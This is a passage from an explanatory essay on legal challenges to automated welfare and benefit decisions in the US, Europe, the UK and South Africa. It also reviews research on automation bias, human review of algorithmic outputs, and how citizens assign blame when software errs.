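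The replacement arrived in January 2019. The claimants' lawyers say in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that it found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care. Medicaid rules entitle people who appeal in time to keep their care until the hearing, but three people who had asked for this went without care for two or three months. The state admitted this but called it a mistake. In 2022 the Eighth Circuit let them sue the officials personally, because the right to adequate notice was already clearly established. At that stage the court had to assume their allegations were true. The state then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to improve its notices, fix the appeals process and keep better statistics.

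That payment was unusual, because states are generally immune from claims for money and their officials often are too. Immunity can also block other remedies. A Nebraskan sued over the loss of her Medicaid cover, on behalf of more than 22,000 people who she said had received inadequate notice, but the same appeals court found that the state's immunity barred the case (Nebraska Appleseed's *8th Circuit Court of Appeals Upholds Dismissal of Nebraska Medicaid Enrollee’s Lawsuit*). The US Supreme Court declined to hear it in January 2026 (SCOTUSblog's *Filyaw v. Corsi*), so it did not decide whether a termination that has already happened counts as a continuing violation. The dispute was about unexplained letters and may not have involved an algorithm, but the same question would arise for someone whose cover an automated system had ended.

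### Idaho's budget formula

The benefits algorithm that courts have examined most fully is an Idaho spreadsheet that set the yearly care budgets of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. When the state cut many of these budgets in 2011, it called the reasons "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong* by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the claimants.

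The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) describes a simple formula that the state used to set people's budgets, and the data behind it. An assessor ticked boxes about a person's needs, and the software began with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For a woman called K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, which made $30,167.94 before further adjustments. To calculate these amounts, the state had started with records of 3,512 people, but so many contained errors or gaps that its statistical software could use only 733, about one in five. One record listed a budget of $24 million. The final data also under-represented one region of the state.

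Managers themselves estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but the state had never checked how many budgets were too low. The state also abolished a human review of disputed budgets, which had raised 62% of those it examined.

The remaining appeals process was a poor substitute. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the department had defined those words. People who lost received no reasons. If they went on to a hearing, the hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the budget. A few points in the booklet where the assessor had scored a person's abilities could change the budget by thousands of dollars, but people could not use the booklet at the hearing because its publisher held the copyright.

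Many of these people could not have appealed alone. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for some of them, testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. Preparing an appeal took hours of gathering documents and persuading witnesses to come, and the hearing usually took another two to four hours. The state didn't pay anyone specifically to do this work. There were 859 people who had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. When the claimants' lawyers asked a manager how the department made sure that someone without a willing helper could appeal, she replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

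In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. He ordered the state to work with the claimants on improving it and to test it regularly. The state also had to define "health and safety" in writing, explain its refusals and let claimants use the relevant parts of the booklet. Before confirming any cut, it had to find a competent person who had committed to helping with the appeal. That requirement goes well beyond Goldberg, where the Court only observed that few people on welfare have the "security, awareness, tenacity, and ability" to appeal.

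The claimants won an injunction that restored over $16 million in assistance (ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*). They then won a settlement, which the judge approved in January 2017, that let people keep their older budget if it was higher while the state built a new system. The state hoped to finish in two years. In March 2025 it still had no new system, and the judge held it in contempt. The judge acknowledged that officials had made serious efforts but found that they had not taken every reasonable step (US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025)). In September 2025, officials were still choosing an assessment (ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025)).

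Secrecy had caused part of the delay. Idaho had chosen a replacement whose publisher would not let claimants see the user's manual. A judge ruled that withholding it throughout an appeal "defies logic", as the ACLU of Idaho reports, and the publisher stopped working with the state. Agencies can create a similar problem for themselves when they sign software contracts that keep a program's reasoning from them, because they then can't explain that reasoning to a court. Friedland describes how the law professor Aniket Kesari and his students read Wisconsin's contract for COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and found that the state had no access to the computations.

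### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

European claimants rely mainly on data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when national or EU law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Most automated benefit decisions would fall under the third exception, so claimants also need to know what their own country's law provides.

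Companies seemed able to avoid the GDPR's limits on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having a clerk approve whatever the computer proposed, or by buying a score from another company and calling the refusal their own decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the second possibility in December 2023, in the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it had not calculated it.

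The SCHUFA ruling could matter for public agencies that buy or share risk scores. But the Court did not say how heavily a decision-maker must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. In SCHUFA's case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If caseworkers follow a risk score in 70% of cases, a lawyer could argue either way and would need evidence about how they use it.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court decided she was entitled to know, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different could be enough, but a complicated formula or a description of every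 step would not be.

This last suggestion is the kind of counterfactual explanation that Huang and Grote criticised. It could help Ruth, the invented claimant whose file wrongly says she can walk 200 metres. If the agency told her that a distance of 20 metres would have changed the result, she would see the mistake at once. But if the program had the right distance and gave it too little weight, the same kind of explanation would not show her the error.

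Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. Judge Winmill had reached much the same compromise over the Idaho booklet, suggesting that a protective order could limit who saw it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and the British changes

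Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including some used to decide who gets public benefits or credit, when the decision seriously affects someone in a way she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies even when a person made the final decision, but it gives no right to have the decision changed. Because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, Article 86 would probably not have helped the victims of a scheme like Robodebt. Article 22 would be more useful there, since it does not depend on whether the software counts as AI.

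Article 86 was due to start on 2 August 2026. But European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved changes to the law that June, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that most duties for these high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. The European Commission had proposed postponing the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a later chapter on enforcement and remedies. The right may therefore already have begun, but it applies only to systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so a claimant cannot safely count on it before December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of such systems, but she also dislikes the delay.

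The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, generally allow significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

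For most people, then, the protection now comes after the decision instead of before it, so it depends more on their willingness to complain. Ruth is better placed than most, because her benefit depends on health data. Social security law also gives her the same right to go to a tribunal whether an official or a program cut her award.

### The South African grant

In South Africa, the disputed system screens applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 for people with almost no income. The grant pays 370 rand a month, less than half the official food poverty line of 855 rand. From April 2022, new regulations required people to apply online and in many cases treated the results of automated checks as final, the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).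 The software searched government databases and checked bank accounts for signs of income.

The software could count any deposit as income. If a man with no income borrowed 700 rand to travel to a funeral, the software would treat him as earning more than the limit of 624 rand a month. It would make the same mistake if he were holding the money for a neighbour. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had estimated that it wanted to reach about 18.3 million people. The fall alone does not show how many refusals were wrong, because both the rules and the method of checking changed.

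The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations, and the High Court in Pretoria found several of them unconstitutional in January 2025. It objected to the online-only applications, the bank and database checks, and an appeals process that repeated the faulty checks, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). It ordered the government to accept applications in person, gradually increase the grant and raise the income limit as the cost of living rises.

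The government appealed, which under South African law normally suspends an order like this one. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that obeying the order could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. The judges wondered whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*). By 25 November they had not given judgment. About eight million people now receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028, and a planned permanent replacement is delayed until the court rules (Damons, 2026, in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

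The High Court's ruling goes further than the American cases because it covers the level of the grant as well as the procedure, which may make it easier to overturn. A court can order an agency to accept paper forms without taking over its budget, but governments usually expect to decide for themselves whether to pay a bigger grant to millions more people.

### What appeal rates can and cannot show

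Appeal success rates seem an obvious way to check whether a system makes good decisions. In Idaho, people won 62% of reconsiderations. Benefit claimants in Britain win about 60% of tribunal hearings, and older Australians won 59% of the aged-care reviews that reached a ruling. In South Africa, the groups challenging the SRD grant said that officials rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

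A high success rate on appeal could mean that the system is bad or that the remedy works, but it doesn't prove either. Suppose two agencies each refuse 10,000 people, and the tribunal always gets the right answer.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 3,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 120 | 120 |
| Correctly refused people who appeal | 80 | 80 |
| Success rate on appeal | 60% | 60% |
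| Share of wrong refusals put right | 60% | 4% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 80 | 2,880 |

Both agencies report the same number of appeals and the same success rate. Agency A makes few mistakes and corrects most of them. At Agency B, nearly a third of refusals are wrong, and almost none of the people wrongly refused get their money. To tell the two apart, someone would have to examine the refusals that nobody appealed.

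A low success rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the original decisions were good or that the appeal repeated the same mistake. The South African groups also said that the database checks had a 33% error rate, referring to people wrongly excluded. If that is right, and people who appealed were at least as likely as others to have a good case, a fair appeal should have reversed about a third of the refusals. The actual success rate of one in a hundred suggests that appeals were checked against the same databases again. These figures come from one side in a lawsuit, but they fit the High Court's description of the process.

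The US Supreme Court faced the same problem in Mathews. The reversal rate for disability decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases were counted. The Court found neither figure persuasive, partly because claimants could add new medical evidence at each stage. A tribunal that rules for a claimant after seeing a new consultant's report hasn't necessarily found that the agency misjudged the earlier one.

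In many systems, very few people appeal. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims denied in 2023 by insurers selling plans through the federal marketplace. It also studied Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans for older Americans, where insurers often have to approve treatment in advance. In 2023 patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals and won 81.7% of those appeals at least in part, so about 90% of all refusals stood in full. The high success rate on appeal is little evidence of whether those remaining refusals were correct. Insurers use both staff and software for these decisions, so the figures do not measure the accuracy of algorithms.

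Some people do not appeal because they know the refusal was right. Others, like Klossner's clients, cannot read the letter or have nobody to help them, and an online-only appeal shuts out people without a phone. The people who most need a decision corrected may therefore be the least able to ask. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks thinks this exclusion is sometimes close to the purpose. In University of Michigan's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, she says many American programmes are "premised on the idea that their first job is diversion".

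Language models may be changing who complains. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, says that these models have drastically increased the workload of many tribunals and complaints bodies. A chatbot could plausibly help a claimant who doesn't know how to write an appeal, although it can't get her a doctor's report. It is an improvement if more people with good cases appeal, but they will wait longer unless the tribunals grow.

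### Can a right to contest repair a faulty system?

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban proposed in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that American law should give people a general right to challenge significant AI decisions, including those by private companies. They thought European law already had such a right but gave too little detail about how it should work. They looked for models in disputes that companies already handle in large numbers. For instance, an American who finds a wrong charge on her credit card bill can dispute it in writing. The card company then has to investigate within a fixed time and cannot collect the money in the meantime. She doesn't need a lawyer, and the company has a reason to finish quickly, two advantages that Robodebt's victims lacked.

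Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, argued in 1974 that hearings could not make a huge welfare system accurate, because so few people use them and each one settles a single case. He wanted agencies to sample their own decisions and manage the quality of the whole system. Automation strengthens his argument, because a careless caseworker may learn from losing an appeal, but a program will apply the same rule to the next person unless somebody changes it.

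The cases mostly support Mashaw's view of single appeals. Australian tribunals set aside Robodebt debts one at a time while the department kept averaging other people's incomes. In Idaho, managers should have seen from the 62% that the formula had a problem, but the state got rid of the reconsiderations instead. Political pressure has sometimes done more. Friedland recalls that when the Reagan administration sent 490,000 notices ending people's disability benefits in the early 1980s, state officials objected so strongly that 23 governors suspended the reviews, and Congress eventually intervened.

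Individual rights can still help uncover systemic errors. Lawyers for a handful of people in Arkansas uncovered the coding mistakes, and lawyers for 16 people in Idaho found that the state had built its formula on a fifth of its data. Both cases began with individuals who had a legal right to reasons and could take an agency to court if it refused to give them. Officials had either missed these problems or not acted on them. The complaints led to larger remedies because a court could rule on the method and, in Idaho, because the judge let the 16 people sue on behalf of everyone in the programme.

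Court challenges depend on lawyers who can afford to wait for payment. After four years of litigation in Idaho, the claimants' legal fees had reached $400,234, which the state had to pay only because the claimants were winning. Someone with a single claim for a few hundred dollars would struggle to find a lawyer.

A right to contest would answer more of Mashaw's objection if a successful challenge affected more people than the one who brought it. When a claimant wins because a rule or data source is wrong, the law could require the agency to find everyone else affected by the error and reopen their cases without waiting for them to appeal. Software makes this easier than it would have been in 1974, since an agency that keeps proper records can search for every decision that used the faulty rule. The Australian government did something like this in 2020, when it refunded Robodebt debts to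 hundreds of thousands of people who had never gone to court. Agencies would still need random checks like those Mashaw wanted, to catch errors that nobody challenges.

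## Studies of officials who review a machine's output

An appeal corrects a wrong decision only after it has taken effect. Many agencies therefore promise that an official will see the machine's result and be able to override it before the decision takes effect. This protects people only if the official notices wrong results, is willing and able to change them, and leaves correct ones alone.

### Experiments on automation bias

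Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Researchers first studied it in settings such as aviation, and more recently in medicine. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

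The best-known experiments on government decisions, by contrast, found that people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In research published in 2023, the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to make a personnel decision about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first study had 605 participants. A second study with 904 participants and a third with 1,345 civil servants confirmed its result.

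These studies could have missed a modest effect. If researchers split 605 people evenly between two kinds of advice, they can usually detect a difference of about 11 percentage points in how many people follow each kind. With 1,345 people, they can detect about 8 points. The studies also tested only whether officials follow algorithms more than they follow experts. An official who accepts bad advice from both equally shows no automation bias by this measure, but she still lets the algorithm's errors through.

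The second study also tested *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the public.

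Experiments may disagree partly because their participants differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon's online labour market, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias had tested experts on tasks from their own work. But the radiologists' results show that expertise is not always enough, and a caseworker with a long queue also has reason to hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

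### How often caseworkers depart from a score

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the program used 24 pieces of data. Eight, such as age, gender and disability, came from registration, and the rest came from a computer-based interview. For example, when asking someone about the main obstacle to returning to work, the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options. Around 30% of people were placed in the third profile, meant for those with the most serious difficulties, and in practice job centres offered them little.

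Clerks could reject the program's result, but early statistics indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. There were reasons to doubt that the program was accurate enough for so few rejections to be reassuring. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and the state audit office found that it could lead to discrimination. If the program had put 100 of every 1,000 people in the wrong profile, clerks who changed ten results could have corrected at most ten of those errors.

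According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Excessive trust in the computer therefore does not fully explain the clerks' inaction. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that clerks were reluctant to override the algorithm despite being critical of it. Some quietly worked around it, so the official override rate understates their disagreement. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the same system, concludes that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all shape whether frontline staff can oversee a program.

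Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better with the child-welfare score described earlier. For a time, a technical fault showed some incorrect scores to the people who screen calls about possible abuse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. This is unusually good evidence because the screeners were making real decisions and did not know about the fault. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the score does not take into account, and this may have helped them notice when a score made no sense.

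Snow's interviews with frontline officials, reported in *From satisficing to artificing*, also suggest that blind obedience is not the norm everywhere. Most officials said they combined algorithmic tools with their own judgement. Ignoring the tools was the next most common response, and simply deferring to them was rare. People may overstate their independence in an interview, but the Allegheny records don't rely on officials' accounts of themselves. Together with the Polish evidence, the records suggest that the third prediction, that reviewers would often approve wrong results, holds much more in some workplaces than in others.

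### Checking what a language model writes

Most of this research concerns scores and categories. Officials now also use language models to summarise files and answer questions about the rules, and these models make different kinds of errors. A wrong summary can read well, so it may be harder to notice than a wrong score, which may look odd to someone who knows the case.

Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI in British public services or make policy on it, between June and August 2025. One interviewee described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that it "called out something completely different". The interviewee said the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read the summary. The story is second-hand and shows only that someone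 caught such an error, and nobody can count the summaries that officials did not check.

Her check presumably worked because she knew what the assessment contained. A colleague who takes over the file and sees only the summary has nothing to compare it with. The colleague could read the original, but if that takes half an hour and the summary takes three minutes, reading both takes longer than reading the original alone. An agency that counts on summaries to save time has an incentive not to ask how many staff go back to the file. The people Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that councils rarely bring up error rates and rework when they discuss AI. Some council staff also use ChatGPT secretly, so their managers can't supervise how they check its output.

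The best recent experiment involves caseworkers at American nonprofits, who help people claim benefits but do not decide the claims. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) built a set of 770 questions about benefit rules and studied how a chatbot's accuracy affects that of the caseworkers who use it. Nava, the company that developed the chatbot, reports a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions based on real experiences. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, the chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. In a separate 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

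This substantial benefit is evidence against the idea that people and machines always work badly together. But *Due Process on Hold* (2026) summarises the trial as showing that such chatbots help when they are accurate, which caseworkers often can't check. Caseworkers gain most on the questions they find hardest, where they are also least likely to recognise a wrong answer. The average improvement is therefore weak evidence of how well they would protect a client from the chatbot's mistakes.

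### When an override makes the decision worse

If a program is more accurate than the official who reviews it, her corrections can do harm. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. The same figures can be applied to 1,000 yes-or-no benefits decisions, assuming the program and the official err independently.

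Suppose a program and the official who reviews its output each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The program is right in 90% of them and the official in 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 260 cases, with the program right in 180 (0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all cases) and the official right in 80 (0.1 × 0.8 = 8%). If the official overrules the program every time they disagree, she makes the results worse. She improves them only if she can pick out disagreements in which she is more likely than not to be right, for instance because she has a medical report that the program never received.

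| What the official does | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Never overrides | 900 |
| Overrides whenever she disagrees | 800 |
| Overrides 40 times on new evidence and is right in 35 | 930 |

People do not seem to be good at choosing which recommendations to change without help. In an experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), participants could adjust an algorithm's recommendations before submitting a prediction. They adjusted recommendations with large errors less often than those with small errors, and by smaller amounts. Their final predictions were slightly less accurate than the recommendations, although the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping a person involved made people more willing to use the algorithm. An agency could therefore win acceptance for a system by adding a reviewer who does not improve its accuracy.

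Overrides can also make decisions less fair. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Some overrode the fair system to suit their own discriminatory preferences. These findings support the case for less discretion, and they give Australia's aged-care department a better reason than uniformity alone for removing its assessors' override. One of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed similarly said that an agency can check an AI tool for bias over time but has no way to know what an official is thinking.

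The Allegheny workers, by contrast, departed from the score more often when it was wrong. Whether an override helps depends on how good the program and the official are, and on what information the official has that the program lacks. An agency has to measure whether overrides help in its own system, because neither the Polish figure nor the laboratory results can show that.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

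*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that human oversight works. Those that discuss research on how people use algorithms usually note that people rely on them too much.

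Green's more important argument is that such rules make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms they would otherwise struggle to defend, by letting them promise that a person will make the final decision. If that person fails to catch the errors, the public has a false sense of security, and the agency and the supplier can blame the official, as Elish feared. On this view, an ineffective reviewer is worse than none, because without one the agency would have had to show that the algorithm itself was good enough.

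Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that the planned human review works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable.

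Green's claim that the vast majority of research shows people cannot oversee algorithms reliably looks somewhat too strong given the Allegheny study and the weaker effects among experts. The argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on that claim, because even if some reviewers catch errors, a law that only requires a reviewer gives an agency no reason to find out whether its own reviewers do. The proposal would be slow and expensive for small agencies, and it leaves open who should give approval and how often an agency must seek it again. An approval based on one language model may mean little after the supplier replaces that model.

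European data protection guidelines say that an organisation cannot avoid the limits on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". But *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) points out that nobody has fully defined what makes oversight meaningful.

### What a reviewer needs

The Polish clerks had the legal power to override the system and a button for doing so, but they lacked time, and many also had good reason to worry about their supervisors. The EDPS draws on work by Sterz and colleagues (2024), who list four conditions for effective oversight. The system must let the official intervene, and she must have the information to judge its result, the authority to change it, and intentions that fit the role. An official who mainly wants to meet a processing target fails the last condition, even if she can intervene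 and has all the relevant information.

Reviewers need more information than an explanation from the same program. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When they received a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation, their choices became significantly less accurate. To correct the false record that Ruth, the invented claimant, can walk 200 metres, a reviewer would get more help from her medical letters or a phone call to her than from a list of the factors that lowered her score.

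A rule against punishing officials for disagreeing with a program should not protect them from all questions, because research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions. The problem in Poland was that a clerk risked questions if she overrode the program but could expect few if she accepted a wrong result. Systems that require a written reason for an override but let staff accept a result with one click create the same imbalance. An agency could also ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, and judge both kinds of decision by whether they were right.

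The EDPS has since published a checklist for organisations. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers whether operators have training and the authority to override or suspend a system, and whether the organisation keeps logs and investigates the causes of failures. An organisation could meet every item and still have reviewers who miss most errors. It could test reviewers more directly by slipping cases with known mistakes into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch, while ensuring that none of those results reach a claimant.

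In 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions ran a live test of a model that helps staff choose which benefit claims to review. Staff in such a system can clear a claimant the model wrongly selected, but they will not see the claims it missed. Knowing that a computer picked a claim may also make them look harder for something wrong with it. To measure both problems, the department could mix randomly chosen claims in with the model's selections without telling staff which are which.

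## Experiments on whom citizens blame

When a reviewer misses a mistake made by software, the agency can try to blame the reviewer, as Green worried it would, or the software. If people are less angry with an agency when software made the mistake, automation gives officials some protection from newspapers and voters. Researchers have tested this with vignette experiments in several countries, and their results conflict.

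### Blame for the organisation

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. It tested whether citizens hold a public body less responsible when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Participants held the public body equally responsible in both cases.

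In China, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) got a different result in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame*. Their 1,098 participants read about an administrative error and blamed the government authorities less if AI had made it or if a person had made the decision with AI's help. Most agencies describe their systems as helping a person decide, so an agency might still be blamed less if it keeps an official involved.

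In one study from *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 770 Americans read about a technology company that had hired almost none of the many women who applied for engineering jobs. An audit had traced this to the first round of screening, where either an algorithm or a personnel specialist consistently gave women lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 when the specialist had given the ratings and 61 when the algorithm had.

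Psychologists often report such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. Here *d* was 12.3 / 29.2, or about 0.42. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had read about the specialist would be angrier roughly 62% of the time.

The reason seems to be that participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than the specialist. This difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. Bigman and colleagues found the same effect for discrimination by race and age, in a British sample of about 1,500 people (*d* = 0.26) and among Norwegian technology workers. The gap was largest among the Norwegians who said they knew most about AI, so ignorance about algorithms doesn't explain it.

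Outrage at an act is different from outrage at the organisation behind it, however. In another study, before participants heard of any discrimination, they were already angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm (24 out of 100) than at one that used a specialist (11). After they heard about it, the figures were about 65 and 60, a difference that could easily be chance. The discrimination therefore added less anger at the automated company, which had started higher. In a further study, people who compared two discriminating companies side by side judged the automated one slightly less harshly (54 against 60). Participants in the last study of the series were also less likely to find a company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated.

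Automation therefore seems to reduce anger at the act more reliably than it protects the organisation, which fits the Dutch result. The Dutch experiment was also large enough for its finding of no reduction to be informative. If the researchers had split their participants among three versions of a story, they could usually have detected an effect of about *d* = 0.14, roughly half the smallest effect that Bigman and colleagues found for outrage at the act.

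### Buying the algorithm from someone else

In the Dutch experiment, citizens held an agency more responsible for a discriminatory algorithm it had developed in-house than for one developed externally. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore weaken accountability.

The public's view is partly reasonable, because an agency controls its own programmers more closely than a supplier's. But an agency that buys software still chooses the supplier, decides how thoroughly to test the product and uses it to process people's claims. The difference in blame also rewards the wrong choice. An agency that wrote its own program and could answer questions about it would get more blame for the same harm than one that had given up access to its software's workings by contract.

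The supplier's reputation also affects how people react. Bigman and colleagues told some participants that the company behind a discriminatory hiring algorithm was run by men and known as a hostile workplace for women. Others read that women ran the company and it paid both sexes equally. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.8 for the first company's algorithm, the same as for a human who discriminated, and 5.0 for the second's. These ratings concerned the algorithm's behaviour, so they don't show how much of the outrage people would direct at the buyer.

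An agency probably can't shift all the blame to someone else. *Public Accountability beyond Institutional Control* surveyed 1,652 Swiss citizens to find out why people blame public institutions for crises that private companies cause. Blame depended partly on how much control people thought an institution had and partly on what they thought it should answer for.

### The person closest to the machine

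Experiments on individuals give less reason to think that using AI shields people from blame. *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction* (Kneer and Loi, 2025) reports experiments with 1,276 people across five areas in which AI is used. When something went wrong, participants held a human agent more responsible than an AI agent, but they blamed the supervisor of an AI agent more than the supervisor of a human one. Kneer and Loi conclude that ordinary people see no responsibility gap, although Danaher's retribution gap remains a possibility. That combination is plausible, since people may blame a supervisor for carelessness without thinking she deserves the punishment they would want for a culprit.

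The blame moves up a level here, but this may still fit Elish's prediction that the nearest employee takes the blame. When a machine does the work, the supervisor may be the nearest employee, as a caseworker who has to approve the machine's results often is.

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy studied how people blame an official with real power. Their 2,765 American participants read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation. The driver then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The judge had either decided alone or received advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

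Participants gave a judge who had followed the algorithm about 9 points more blame, on a 100-point scale, than one who had decided alone. A judge who had rejected its advice to imprison the driver also got more blame than one who had decided alone, by about 6 points. Participants blamed the algorithm as well, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. These differences were small, and in a follow-up with 1,423 people they were even smaller and no longer statistically significant. There was some evidence that participants thought a judge who relied on the algorithm had given up part of the job.

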